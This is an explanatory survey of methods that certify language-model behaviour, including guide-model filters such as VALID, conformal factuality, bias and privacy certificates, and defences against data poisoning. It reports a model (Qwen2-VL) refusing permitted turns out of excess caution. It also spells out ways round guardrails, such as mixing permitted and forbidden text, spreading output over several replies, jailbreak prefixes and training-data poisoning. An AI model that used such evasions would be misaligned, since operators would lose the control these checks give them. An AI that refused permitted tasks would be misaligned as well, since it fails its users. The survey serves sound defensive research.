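An atomic certificate covers a single reply *y*, such as one particular plan for tax fraud. It guarantees that, for every prompt *x*, the system writes *y* with probability at most ε<sub>*y*</sub>. A domain certificate extends this guarantee to every reply in a forbidden set, with the same bound ε for each.

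The deployer decides which replies to forbid. Emde and colleagues would not forbid a medical chatbot from repeating "The sky is blue", because that reply, though off topic, harms nobody and no attacker wants it. They would forbid advice on tax fraud. They might also forbid love poems, because people who use the chatbot as a free poetry service add to the deployer's computing bill. Nobody can list every forbidden reply, so they calculate ε over a finite test set of off-topic texts.

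### The guide model

VALID uses two language models. A large general model, *L*, writes the replies. The deployer trains a much smaller guide model, *G*, from scratch on texts about the permitted subject. *G* does not receive the prompt and only assigns a probability to each reply. This probability is much higher for typical text on the subject than for other text of the same length.

The system answers a prompt *x* as follows:

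1. *L* writes a reply *y* of *N* tokens.
2. The system divides the reply's probability under *L* by its probability under *G*. If the ratio *L*(*y*|*x*)/*G*(*y*) is at most 2<sup>*kN*</sup>, it sends the reply.
3. Otherwise it discards the reply and *L* tries again. After *T* failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

The deployer chooses *k*. With *k* = 5, a reply may be, on average per token, up to 32 (2<sup>5</sup>) times as likely under *L* as under *G*.

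Suppose that *N* = 20, *k* = 5 and *T* = 1, so the ratio may be at most 2<sup>100</sup>. *G* gives an off-topic reply a probability of 2<sup>−10</sup> per token, or 2<sup>−200</sup> in total. The system therefore sends this reply only if its probability under *L* is at most 2<sup>−100</sup>. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes *L* almost certain to write the reply, the ratio is far too high and the system discards the reply. No prompt can make the system send it with a probability above 2<sup>−100</sup>, or about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup>.

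An on-topic reply might have a probability of 2<sup>−3</sup> per token under *G*, or 2<sup>−60</sup> in total. The same calculation gives a limit of 2<sup>40</sup>. No probability exceeds 1, so the reply always passes and the certificate does not restrict it.

The general proof is short. Let *M* be the whole system. *M* sends *y* on a given attempt only if it has rejected all earlier attempts, *L* now writes *y*, and *y* passes the test. The probability of this is at most *L*(*y*|*x*). If *y* fails the test for this prompt, *M* never sends it. If *y* passes, *L*(*y*|*x*) is at most 2<sup>*kN*</sup>*G*(*y*). Adding up the *T* attempts gives

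*M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2<sup>*kN*</sup> · *T* · *G*(*y*).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt.

The allowance grows with the length of the reply because the ratio does too. Suppose *L* gives every token a probability of 0.1, while *G* gives 0.05 to on-topic tokens and 0.01 to off-topic ones. The ratio is 2 per token for on-topic text and 10 per token for off-topic text. A ten-token on-topic reply has a total ratio of 1,024, but a one-token off-topic reply has a ratio of only 10. No single limit on the total would accept the first and reject the second, but any per-token limit between 2 and 10 would. The disadvantage is that the factor 2<sup>*kN*</sup> weakens the certificate for long replies.

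### The copyright method behind it

Emde and colleagues adapted VALID from work by Vyas, Kakade and Barak (*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, 2023), who wanted to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. Vyas and colleagues call a model *k*-near access-free if, for every protected work, none of the model's outputs is more than 2<sup>*k*</sup> times as probable as under a "safe" model trained without that work. A safe model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a page of a novel it wasn't trained on, so if *k* is small, the near access-free model is also very unlikely to reproduce it.

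To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For every possible output, they take the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then scale the results up to add to 1. Suppose each model outputs a different memorised work half the time, and the two otherwise behave identically. Each memorised work has zero probability under the other model, so the combined model never outputs either. Calculating these probabilities is impractical for long texts, so they also propose drawing outputs from an ordinary model and discarding any that are much less probable under a safe model than under the ordinary one. VALID does the same, with *G* as the safe model.

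*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2025) proves that the scaling step can make the model copy a work word for word when a prompt describes only the work's ideas. For example, the model trained on a book might always answer such a prompt with the book's text, while the other model gives that text a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup>. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is then 10<sup>−30</sup> for the book's text and zero for every other text, so scaling raises the probability of the book's text to 1. The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds, but its *k* depends on the prompt and is about 100 here, so the guarantee gives no protection for this prompt.

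VALID avoids this failure because it declines to answer after *T* attempts instead of scaling up whatever remains. Its reference model also ignores the prompt. In the copyright method, a safe model will repeat a protected text if the user pastes it into the prompt and asks for it. Vyas and colleagues consider this acceptable, since the user already had the text. In a restricted chatbot, the same behaviour would be a loophole, because an attacker could give instructions to the reference model as well.

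Cohen also cites a legal objection to near-access-freeness: a person who copied a work cannot defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

### Tests on three subjects

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects.

| Permitted subject | Large model | Parameters in the guide | Off-topic test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B | 33.7 million | Film reviews, Bible passages and other prose |
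| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B | 109.3 million | The same texts and news on other topics |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Answers to general-knowledge questions |

They chose *k* so that the false rejection rate, the share of on-topic texts that VALID refuses, was 10%. With this *k*, 95% of the off-topic texts had a bound below 10<sup>−10</sup> for all three subjects. In the medical test, however, they removed answers that could also be medical, such as "10 million people every year", and concentrated on replies of at least ten tokens. The results therefore provide little evidence about short replies.

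A deployer would more likely start from the ε it needs. In the medical test with *T* = 1, a domain certificate at ε = 10<sup>−5</sup> had a false rejection rate of 15%. The team also tested VALID on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. A question counted as correct only if *L* chose the right short answer (yes, no or maybe) and VALID accepted the longer reference answer. The score was 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% at ε = 10<sup>−5</sup> and 47.7% at ε = 10<sup>−10</sup>. Of the questions that *L* answered correctly, VALID therefore accepted the reference answer for about 91% at the looser setting and 65% at the stricter one.

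Results were much worse on medical exam questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. The score was 14.1% at ε = 10<sup>−10</sup>, and only 37.1% even at ε = 1, which guarantees nothing. Emde and colleagues had trained the guide on PubMedQA, and it treated many exam answers as off topic. They expect that also training it on exam questions would help. A deployer would need training texts that cover everything its users may legitimately ask.

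Allowing more attempts reduces false rejections, provided *L* varies its replies. With *T* = 5 and *k* above 2, the false rejection rate was roughly half the rate with one attempt, while the bound was only five times as high.

A chatbot made from a small subject-only model would also stay on topic, but it would answer badly. In a toy character-sorting test, such a model produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for a general model.

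### From one reply to all forbidden replies

Countless differently worded answers could help someone commit tax fraud. VALID limits the probability of each answer separately, but not their total probability. Emde and colleagues note that summing these atomic bounds would limit the total, but they consider this intractable because the forbidden set is so large and hard to describe. They use the highest single bound instead.

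The difference matters in the paper's example of a service that receives ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden reply a year. The paper recommends an ε of about 10<sup>−9</sup>. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so any particular forbidden reply would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average. But if the test set contains 10,000 forbidden replies and each appears at that maximum rate, the service could send about 3,150 of them a year.

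A bound on the total follows directly from the proof. Let F<sub>*N*</sub> be the set of all forbidden replies of *N* tokens, and *G*(F<sub>*N*</sub>) the total probability that the guide gives them. Adding up the individual bounds gives

*M*(F<sub>*N*</sub>|*x*) ≤ 2<sup>*kN*</sup> · *T* · *G*(F<sub>*N*</sub>).

This bound is useful only if *G*(F<sub>*N*</sub>) is well below 1/(2<sup>*kN*</sup>*T*). With *N* = 20, *k* = 5 and *T* = 1, the guide's probability of going off topic would have to be below 2<sup>−100</sup>. Sampling could never confirm this, since even three million samples with none off topic would give an upper limit of only about one in a million. With that limit, the bound on the total for 20 tokens would be above 1 unless *k* were below 1.

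The bound on the total can still be useful for a small family of replies. Suppose again that *G* gives each forbidden reply of 20 tokens a probability of 2<sup>−200</sup>, so each has a bound of 2<sup>−100</sup>. With 32 suitable choices for each token, there are 2<sup>100</sup> such replies and their bounds add up to 1. With only eight choices, there are 2<sup>60</sup> replies and the total is at most 2<sup>−40</sup>, or about one in a trillion. VALID could therefore protect a secret that can be worded in relatively few ways, but it cannot rule out off-topic conversation in general.

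The medical tests show the same gap in practice. With one attempt, a reply passes exactly when its probability under *L* is no higher than its bound. At a false rejection rate of 10%, VALID rejected at least 99% of the ready-made off-topic answers. Emde and colleagues also had *L* write its own replies to the off-topic questions. Their figures imply that at least 10% of these replies passed at the same false rejection rate, and more than half passed at a false rejection rate of 1%. The false rejection rate had to be around 20% before fewer than about a tenth passed. These results don't violate the certificate, because each reply that passed was individually improbable.

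### Methods that limit the total

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, limit the total probability of an unsafe reply by combining several models, some of which may be unsafe. In each round, their system draws a reply from a randomly chosen model and calculates that reply's probability under every model. It accepts the reply with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest values divided by the average of all of them. If it accepts no reply in *R* rounds, it declines to answer. For any prompt and any set of unsafe replies, the total probability of an unsafe reply is at most *R* times the average for the *s* safest models. For example, if *s* = 2, *R* = 10 and the two safest models each give an unsafe reply once in a million times, the limit is one in 100,000.

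This guarantee depends on how the models respond to the prompt, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that some jailbreaks work on many models. They consider the method better suited to backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) studies a related system in which an attacker fully controls the unsafe models.

VALID's guide *G* could be one of the two models in such a system, with *L* as the other and *s* = 1. For every prompt, the total probability of an off-topic reply would then be at most *R* times its probability under the guide, without the factor 2<sup>*kN*</sup>. However, *R* would have to be similarly large. If typical replies are twice as probable per token under *L* as under *G*, the system accepts a 20-token reply only about once in 2<sup>20</sup> rounds, so *R* must be around a million for the system to answer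 most prompts. Kalai and colleagues prove that their trade-off between risk and declining to answer is optimal, so a better limit of this kind would require a guide closer to *L* on permitted subjects.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) also addresses copyright, but without discarding whole replies. At each token, the system blends the probabilities of a capable model with those of a safe one, keeping the total divergence from the safe model within a set budget. It can save unused budget for later tokens. The method removed up to 75% of the measurable difference in copying between the two models, and in one pairing it took 1.1 times as long as the capable model alone. He, Hayase and colleagues suggest using it wherever a trusted model should constrain a more capable one, which could include keeping a chatbot on topic.

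Their main guarantee limits the average logarithm of the ratio over all replies, rather than the largest ratio, so it is weaker for rare replies. With a budget of 10 bits, a reply with probability 2<sup>−100</sup> under the safe model could still appear about 10% of the time. A 10-bit limit on the largest ratio would cap that reply's probability at 2<sup>−90</sup>. He and colleagues show that their method can also enforce this stricter limit.

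*C-SafeGen* (2026) instead uses a separate guardrail model to score the risk of each output. The method gives a high-confidence upper limit on that risk for a given configuration of the system, so the limit depends on the guardrail model's scores.

### What the guide misses

Because the guide does not receive the question, it cannot check whether a reply answers it properly. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year", which is a good reply to "How often is a tax report due?" but a terrible one to "How often should I shower?" They suggest training *L* to repeat the subject of the question, so that the second reply would contain the word "shower" and look off topic.

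The guide also captures meaning poorly, so it may give similar probabilities to opposite instructions, such as "Take this medicine with alcohol" and "Do not take this medicine with alcohol". Emde and colleagues accept that VALID can stop a model from discussing other subjects but probably cannot make its advice good. A medical chatbot's most dangerous replies may well be on topic, and the certificate does not restrict those.

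An attacker can also get round the certificate by mixing subjects, because the test averages over the whole reply. With *k* = 5, an on-topic token with a probability of 2<sup>−3</sup> leaves two bits of the allowance unused, while an off-topic token with a probability of 2<sup>−10</sup> exceeds it by five. Fifty on-topic tokens therefore offset 20 off-topic ones. An attacker could ask for a paragraph about headaches followed by a tip on tax fraud, and the bound for the combined reply would be 1. Emde and colleagues consider a related attack, in which *L* first repeats a string that is highly probable under *G*, and argue that it is difficult because the attacker cannot inspect *G*. But mixing subjects doesn't require inspecting *G*, since anyone can ask for ordinary medical text. Requiring every stretch of 20 tokens to pass the test would restore the protection, though it would probably cause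 more false rejections.

An attacker can also spread a text over several replies. Cohen proves that near-access-freeness fails in this way, because each answer may reveal a little of the training data and a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct all of it. VALID's bounds are also weak for short replies. If *G* gives a one-token reply a probability of 2<sup>−10</sup>, the bound for that reply at *k* = 5 is 2<sup>−5</sup>, or about 3%. In the worst case, an attacker who could recognise the right token would need about 32 requests per token, or 640 for a text of 20 tokens. The bound for the same text in a single reply would be 2<sup>−100</sup>. A minimum reply length would make this attack harder.

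### Whether every guardrail must fail

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) appears to rule out guarantees like VALID's. Vassilev is a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. NIST announced the article that June and said the proof implies that there will always be a prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules.

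The argument assumes that a system contains information its operator wants to withhold, and that a policy with finitely many rules marks some prompts as unacceptable. It models the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement. The first theorem allows prompts of any length, and the second covers prompts that fit within a model's input limit. Under both theorems, there is a true statement the checker can never verify.

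The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses the statement "every program that prints the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *n* is a large number. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so if there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement must be true for some of them. A program could search through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first prompt for which it finds a proof of the statement. This program needs only enough space to store *n* and some fixed instructions, so it is much shorter than *n* bits. If it printed a prompt, it would disprove the statement it had just verified. The checker can therefore never verify the statement for any prompt.

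The unprovable statement is about the length of computer programs. A filter can block a prompt without calculating the length of the shortest program that prints it, so the theorem does not show that any prompt gets past the filter. Vassilev nevertheless concludes that some prompts will evade any policy. One counterexample is a useless filter that blocks every prompt. The proof also relies on a program that can go through the unacceptable prompts one by one. Such a program must recognise them, so it could serve as a perfect filter for that policy.

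Vassilev intends the argument to cover systems that check replies, which would include VALID, as well as those that check prompts. The two theorems do not conflict, because VALID does not need to prove anything about individual prompts. The broader claim in the NIST announcement does conflict with VALID for some rules. For example, VALID can use a finite procedure to enforce a rule that a particular reply must have a probability of at most 2<sup>−100</sup>, and no prompt can break that rule. The claim may be right in practice for a rule that the chatbot must never say anything off topic, and VALID does not contradict it there.

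In the NIST announcement, Vassilev recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and preparing to limit the damage when one succeeds. This advice does not depend on the theorem. An operator of VALID could follow it by looking for unwanted replies with high bounds, including replies that mix permitted and forbidden subjects, and adding them to the test set.

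## Certifying how often a model misbehaves

VALID can keep a medical chatbot from writing a particular off-topic reply, but it does not distinguish good medical advice from bad. Nobody can prove that a large language model never gives bad advice, and for current models the claim would be false. A certifier can still put an upper limit on how often a model answers badly, for example by showing with 95% confidence that the model answers at least 92% of a certain kind of question correctly.

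The procedure has four steps:

1. The certifier writes a specification, a program that generates prompts at random from a stated distribution.
2. The program draws *n* independent prompts, and the model answers each one.
3. A judge marks each answer as acceptable or not. The judge may be a simple text comparison, a trained classifier or another language model.
4. A statistical formula, usually the Clopper–Pearson interval, turns the count into lower and upper limits on the true rate.

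The method gives a distributional guarantee and needs only the model's answers, so it works for models of any size, including those a company offers only through an online interface.

### Questions built from a map of facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network in which each node is an entity, such as a disease or a film, and each link is a relation between two entities. *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) generates questions by walking through such a graph at random. A walk might lead from a film to one of its actors and then to the actor's birthplace. The model must name the last entity from the first one and the relations between them. The prompt includes several possible answers and a passage about each entity on the walk, so the model has to read and combine facts rather than remember them. The version published in 2026 has a more fitting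 title, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*.

In the harder version, the program shuffles the passages and adds a distractor, a passage that leads away from the answer. If the walk goes through one actor, the distractor might describe another actor in the same film.

Each certificate covers the questions that start from one entity and uses 250 samples at 95% confidence. The table gives the average lower and upper limits on the share of correct answers, for general facts from Wikidata and medical facts from the PrimeKG database.

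| Model | General, plain | General, with distractors | Medical, plain | Medical, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–89% | 64–75% | 97–100% | 92–98% |
| GPT-4o | 80–89% | 62–74% | 97–100% | 85–95% |
| Phi-3 (14 billion parameters) | 54–66% | 33–45% | 93–98% | 75–85% |
| Llama (11 billion) | 50–63% | 33–45% | 91–97% | 84–92% |
| Llama (1 billion) | 30–41% | 22–33% | 43–56% | 39–52% |

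On a fixed set of medical questions without distractors, Phi-3 scored 98% and the larger Llama model 97%. With distractors, Llama did better. Both models are now old. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that fixed test sets inflate performance, but most of the difference comes from the distractors, and an ordinary test that included them would have shown it too. The certificate adds a precise description of the questions it covers and a margin of error.

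### Pairs of prompts that should get the same treatment

Some failures show up only when two answers are compared. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a model prompts that differ only in the group they mention. For example, they ask it to complete the same sentence about a male engineer and about a female engineer. A judge checks whether the answers treat the groups differently. The tests cover gender in 250 sentences about professions and race in 48 statements of stereotypes.

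The random part is a prefix that the program puts in front of both prompts. The team used three distributions of prefixes. In the first, the prefix consists of random tokens. The second starts from a well-known jailbreak, inserts instructions from other jailbreaks at random and changes a few tokens. The third adds random noise to the numbers that represent the jailbreak inside the model, which is possible only if the model's parameters are public.

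Without a prefix, at least 99% of the answers about professions were unbiased for all nine models tested. Prefixes of random tokens made little difference. With mixed jailbreaks, the average lower and upper bounds on the unbiased share fell to 22–42% for Mistral-7B, 44–67% for GPT-3.5 and 60–83% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, but stayed at 92–100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For GPT-4 they were 80–96%, although 99.9% of its answers were unbiased with the original jailbreak, so a test with only that jailbreak would have missed the problem.

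Each of these certificates uses only 50 samples. Even if all 50 responses are unbiased, the lower limit on the rate of unbiased responses is 93%, so the method cannot distinguish a model that is biased 5% of the time from one that never is. Refusals also count as unbiased, and some of the best results come from models that often declined to answer.

### A programming language for specifications

The certificates for facts and for bias each needed their own software. *Lumos* presents a programming language in which a certifier can write both, along with many other specifications. Every program samples part of a graph, turns it into a prompt, and reports whether the answer was acceptable. The specification "Braking in Rain" tests models that answer questions about pictures:

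1. The graph has nodes for the vehicle, a barrier, an empty road, clear weather and rain. The program chooses at random whether the barrier or the empty road lies ahead of the vehicle, and adds rain.
2. It sends a description of this scene to a driving simulator, which produces a picture from the vehicle's point of view.
3. It shows the model the picture and asks, "Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here?"
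4. The right answer is "yes" if the program chose the barrier and "no" otherwise. The program compares the model's answer with it.
5. After 200 independent runs, the language's built-in statistics turn the number of correct answers into a 95% interval.

Nobody has to label the pictures, because the program determines what is in each scene. The table shows results for two small models with about seven billion parameters each.

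| Test | Llava, clear | Llava, rain | Qwen2-VL, clear | Qwen2-VL, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the vehicle stop? | 19–30% | 58–71% | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Is a right turn possible? | 89–96% | 50–62% | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Does a building block the route? | 58–73% | 48–63% | 76–88% | 81–91% |

In the test of right turns in the rain, the correct answer is always "yes", so Qwen2-VL failed by refusing turns that it could have made. In one example, it advised against turning because of poor visibility. A model that approved every turn would score 100%. The team highlights Qwen2-VL's collapse on this test as a critical safety risk, but Llava's errors in the braking test are more worrying, since in one of them it told the vehicle to drive on towards a clearly visible barrier. A certificate bounds the rate of whatever the specification counts as an error, which may be excessive caution rather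 than dangerous advice.

The language starts each run from the same state to keep the runs independent, but it cannot control outside tools. A language model acting as the judge must start a new session each time so that earlier verdicts cannot influence later ones.

Specifications can also adapt to the model's responses. In one test of harmful conversations, the program moves to a milder question if the model refuses and a more harmful one if it complies. The team found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct programs for all the specifications in the paper from plain English descriptions, though some descriptions needed up to three revisions.

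### Calculating a probability instead of sampling it

One sampled answer shows only whether that answer was acceptable. For some properties, a program called Beaver can calculate bounds on the probability that a model answers a given prompt acceptably, accounting for every answer the model could write. *Lumos* uses Beaver to test whether models reveal private email addresses. Each prompt starts with a random mixture of jailbreak instructions, followed by text from the Enron emails, a public archive of a bankrupt company's correspondence, and asks for the next address.

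Beaver requires a property that an answer cannot satisfy again once it has violated it. If the beginning of an answer reveals a private address, every continuation does too, so Beaver can count all the continuations at once. Suppose the beginnings that already reveal the address have a total probability of 0.25, and the complete answers known not to reveal it have a total probability of 0.60. The answers that make up the remaining 0.15 may or may not reveal it, so the model keeps the address private with a probability between 0.60 and 0.75. These bounds have no sampling error, but calculating them requires access to the model's token probabilities.

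The prompts are still a random sample, so the final certificate holds with 95% confidence. The experiment used ten email texts with 50 random prefixes each. On average, the small model Qwen-3 (4 billion parameters) kept the address private with a probability between 52% and 76%, so it revealed an address at least 24% of the time. For Llama 3.2 (3 billion), the range was 39% to 90%.

When the team sampled one answer per prompt in the usual way, the range was 94% to 99% for both models. Sampling measures the model's behaviour under its default settings for choosing tokens, whereas Beaver covers every answer to which the model gives some probability. An operator who controls the settings may care more about the sampled rate. Beaver's calculated rate is more relevant if users can change the settings or ask for many answers.

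### Typing errors and changes of layout

Users also vary their prompts unintentionally. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) study random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning, such as typing errors, invisible characters and a different layout. For tasks where the model's first token is its answer, they ask how much a random change can shift the score of each possible answer.

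Such changes have two effects. They shift the score on average, and they scatter it around that average. Let *C* be an upper limit on the average shift and *V* an upper limit on the variance, a measure of the scatter. For a set of *m* prompts, the probability is at least 1 − φ that no score moves by more than

*C* + √(*Vm*/φ).

Suppose typing errors lower a score by 0.5 to 0.9 on average, depending on the prompt. With *V* = 0.0002, *m* = 10 and φ = 0.05, the limit is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. Adding a constant 0.7 to the score reduces the average shift to at most 0.2 in either direction, so the limit falls to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. This correction requires no retraining and no knowledge of the right answers. It doesn't always help, because a shift can also move a score further from the point at which the answer changes.

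The formula covers only the *m* prompts themselves. To certify a whole population of prompts, Zhou and colleagues set aside 30 of the 200 examples for each task (15%), with 200 random changes each. This supports only a rough guarantee, because even if the model handled all 30 examples perfectly, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of new examples it mishandles would be 9.5%. Further changes to the same 30 examples would not lower this limit, because they give no information about other examples.

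### Choosing a threshold that meets a target

The certificates above measure the error rate of a finished system. Conformal methods instead adjust the system until its error rate meets a target. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied them to factual errors in 2024. Their method, conformal factuality, splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score, and deletes those that score below a threshold.

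To set the threshold, the certifier collects *n* calibration answers and has a judge check every claim in them. Suppose one answer contains four claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the claim with 0.6 is false. The threshold must be just above 0.6 to leave nothing false, which also deletes the true claim with 0.4. The certifier finds the lowest adequate threshold for each answer and sorts these *n* values from smallest to largest. For a tolerated error rate α, the system uses the value at position

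*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration answers and α = 0.1, this is the 90th value.

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the new answer is no different in kind from the calibration answers, so any order of the 100 answers is equally likely. The new answer's own lowest adequate threshold is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. It is among the 90 smallest with a probability of at least 90%, and when it is, the chosen threshold is high enough to remove every false claim. This guarantee holds even if the scores are inaccurate, but the system then has to delete more claims.

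The guarantee is an average over prompts. A system that is right on 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones is right on 91.2% overall if 80% of the questions are easy. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the calibration for long answers, but its guarantee is still an average over prompts. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that provides guarantees for separate groups of prompts.

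### What is left after the deletions

A conformal system can meet its target by deleting every claim, because an empty answer contains no false claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how often this happens in systems that search for documents several times before answering, using 60 questions from each of three datasets. Before deletions, the retrieved evidence supported every claim in 56% to 76% of the answers. With a target of 95%, the share rose to between 95.8% and 97.2%, counting empty answers as successes. The table shows what remained of the answers.

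| Model | Questions | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 22.0% | 8.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 31.9% | 14.9% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 51.4% | 28.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
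| GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, an answer that reaches the user has a 28% chance of containing an unsupported claim, even though the system meets its 95% target. Raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of answers with any claims left after filtering from 65% to 10%, but 70% to 74% of the remaining answers were fully supported at every setting. The stricter filter was therefore hardly better than deleting answers at random. This is probably because the score measures how closely a claim resembles a retrieved document, and a claim with a wrong date resembles its source almost as closely as one with the right date.

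The small calibration set made the problem worse. With 30 answers and a 95% target, the formula selects the 30th value, the largest, so one confident false claim can set the threshold for every future answer. The expected success rate is 30/31, or 96.8%, close to what Rehman and Yeh measured. According to *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026), the success rate in standard conformal prediction exceeds the target by at most 1/(*n* + 1), so more calibration data would reduce the waste.

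Better scores help more, and they need not take much computation. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model trained to check whether a text supports a claim did as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But the filter only deletes, so no score can add a missing fact. The paper therefore proposes measuring whether a filtered answer still contains enough to answer the question.

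Deletion is especially harmful when claims depend on one another, since a proof with a missing step may be useless. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates how the model generates answers instead of deleting claims from them, and favours answers whose claims score well together. It reports that this gives more useful answers than deletion at the same target, particularly when claims are closely linked.

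Other successors change what they guarantee. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) returns a set of answers that contains at least one correct answer at the promised rate. This is useful for someone who can recognise the correct answer, but the others may all be wrong. *IntroConformal* (2026), for models that describe pictures, limits the average share of false claims. An answer with one false claim in ten has an error of 0.1, and an empty answer has an error of zero.

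### Different prompts, mistaken judges and attackers

All these guarantees depend on the prompts used for sampling or calibration. Suppose a certificate limits failures to 1%, but 5% of real prompts are of a kind that the program never generates. The model might fail on all of those, so the overall limit rises to 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or 5.95%. If real users instead send the same prompts as in the test but in different proportions, with no prompt more than three times as common, the limit is 3%. A certifier can make these corrections only by knowing how far the distribution of real prompts can differ from the test distribution, and few operators know this in advance.

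Chen and colleagues tested such a mismatch for conformal factuality. When they calibrated with claims written by GPT-4 and applied the threshold to answers from another model, the success rate fell below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers restored the success rate but left many more answers empty.

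The judge's mistakes distort the result even if the prompts are right. If the judge catches at least three quarters of all failures, an upper limit of 1% on the measured failure rate implies a limit of 1%/0.75, or about 1.3%, on the true rate. The judge used by Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues agreed with people in 76% of cases, but that figure combines missed bias with false alarms, so it can't be used for this correction. False alarms make a model look worse than it is. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of good answers, no number of samples is enough to certify a failure rate much below 1%. In Rehman and Yeh's experiments, the same model wrote and judged the answers, so false claims that the model tends to rate as true could go unnoticed in both the calibration and the test.

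As with any distributional guarantee, an attacker can look for the rare prompts that the test missed. If a model fails on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 300 samples has a 97% chance of finding no failure. Including attacks in the distribution helps only if they are sampled often enough to affect the failure count. Random prefixes of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 include every possible jailbreak of that length, but the chance of drawing any particular one is about one in 10<sup>90</sup>. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues therefore say their certificates cover average behaviour, even for the mixed jailbreaks.

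### Certifying one failure in a billion

Sampling is impractical for certifying very low failure rates, even when the prompts are representative and the judge is perfect. If *n* samples contain no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Certifying a rate of at most one in a billion therefore takes about three billion samples with no failures, or 95 years at one answer per second. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 billion samples.

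Conformal methods face a similar constraint. The position *k* in the sorted list can't exceed the number of calibration answers *n*, so an error rate of α requires at least 1/α − 1 answers. A 5% error rate requires only 19, but a rate of one in a billion requires almost a billion, with every claim in them checked. VALID's limits can be far smaller because they don't come from counting failures, but they cover only individual replies.

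## Certifying answers against tampered training data and retrieved documents

The guarantees so far concern a finished model and the text or picture it is given. An attacker can also tamper with the examples a model learns from, which researchers call data poisoning, or with the documents it looks up before answering. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted malicious documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed for a successful attack stayed almost the same, although the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. A certificate against poisoning should therefore be judged by the number of tampered examples it covers, since even a tiny percentage of a large dataset may be more than an attacker needs.

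### One vote for each part of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) certifies image classifiers by limiting the influence of each training example. A fixed rule assigns each example to one of many parts, based only on the example's content. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values. The method trains a separate network on each part, and the networks vote on the label of a new image.

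Adding or removing one example alters one part, so it changes one network and at most one vote. Let *V*<sub>1</sub> be the number of votes for the leading label and *V*<sub>2</sub> the number for the runner-up. As in Levine and Feizi's defence against stickers, each changed vote can reduce the lead by two. The label therefore withstands *k* changes if

*V*<sub>1</sub> − *V*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 2*k* + 1.

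With votes of 70, 20 and 10, the lead is 50, so 24 changes cannot alter the winner. At worst, they would leave the leader ahead by 46 votes to 44, and a 25th would produce a tie. Editing an existing example can count as two changes, because the edited version may belong to a different part.

This certificate has no sampling error, but it requires training to be repeatable. Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random choices made during training, so the same part always produces the same network. The proof also applies to data that has already been tampered with. If a company's dataset differs from an untampered version by at most 24 additions or removals, the untampered version would have produced the same label in the vote above.

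The last column of the table gives the largest number of changes for which the system correctly labels and certifies at least half of the test pictures.

| Training data | Parts | Accuracy of a single network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
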